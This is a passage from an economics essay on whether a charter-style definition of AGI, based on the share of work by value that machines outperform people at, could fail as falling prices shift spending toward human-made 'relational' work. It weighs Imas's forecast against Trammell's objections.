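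$$\frac{10}{10 + 9} \approx 53\%.$$

By improving, the machines have reduced the share of work by value at which they outperform people to only 47 percent, so they no longer meet the definition. If the price fell by 99 percent instead, the share would be about 8 percent.

Something like this has happened with computing. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy has been falling, even though the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold. But Patel also points out that an H100, an advanced AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because smarter models had made computing more useful. So the fall may have ended for now.

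#### Why spending might shift towards people

This calculation assumes that people buy the same quantities as before, which leaves them with 81 they no longer need to spend. Imas expects people to spend much of such savings in what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of the value. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

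The argument starts from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, although Americans eat at least as much. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The most important question is therefore what people will want as AI makes them richer.

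Imas thinks they will want things that other people can't have, because nobody ever has enough exclusivity. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. The experiment with art prints suggested that human work gains more value from being exclusive than AI work does. Imas also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

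Imas says in a separate interview, Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, that goods valued for being made by humans could become most of the economy if automation is slow enough for people to adjust. He is more cautious in his essay, where he allows that wages could fall as a share of all income and expects the shift mainly in rich countries.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a partly similar forecast. They expect machines to take over any work with measurable results, and some people to move into work valued for status and human connection. They also expect people to earn money by checking what machines produce and taking responsibility when it goes wrong. If customers paid mainly to have someone they could sue, this work would depend on a rule about who can be liable, and improving the machine wouldn't help it compete.

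#### Doubts about the forecast

Trammell, Imas's main critic, agrees that the forecast is possible and gives a simple model in which it comes true. Let $K$ be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and $L$ the quantity of human-made ones, and let people's satisfaction be

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so the preference for human work is mild. But once people have plenty of machine-made goods, more of them add almost no satisfaction, and their price collapses. With $L$ fixed at 1, human-made goods account for 12 percent of spending when $K$ is 2, 52 percent when $K$ is 5, and 99 percent when $K$ is 10.

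Trammell's main objection is that the 10 won't stay fixed, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People today spend almost nothing on singers, because no number of horses makes up for not having a car or a phone. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the American economy. Machines that can invent products should add new ones even faster.

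In the sum above, this would mean people buy more of everything else as it gets cheaper. If they bought ten times as much, spending on it would return to 90 and human-valued work would return to 10 percent of the total. If they bought twenty times as much, which would require higher incomes, human-valued work would fall to about 5 percent.

Forethought's essay gives other reasons for doubt. Like human work, natural beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce, because nobody can make more of them. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. Enjoying human work also takes time, and as machine entertainment gets better, people who spend an evening at a merely good play will give up a better evening elsewhere.

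Imas replied in the interview with Patel that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector consists mostly of ordinary jobs like the doctor's. His essay notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But the size of these sectors doesn't show how much people would pay for a human once a machine could do the job as well. Parents pay human teachers today partly because no machine can yet run a classroom of seven-year-olds. Imas admits that the data are missing, and he wants economists to ask people, task by task, how much extra they would pay to keep a human involved.

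Trammell's case seems stronger for the long run, since new products have repeatedly kept people from running out of things to buy. But a definition like the charter's could fail long before then. If work valued for being done by humans passed half of all spending for even a few years, perhaps while prices were falling faster than anyone could invent new products, no system would count as AGI during those years.

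A drafter could prevent this by fixing the weights at a particular date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. If the law used the spending pattern from before the price cut, machines in the example would stay at 90 percent however cheap their work became. But the weights would go out of date. A definition based on the American workforce of 1900 would give farm work about 40 percent of the weight and computer programming none.
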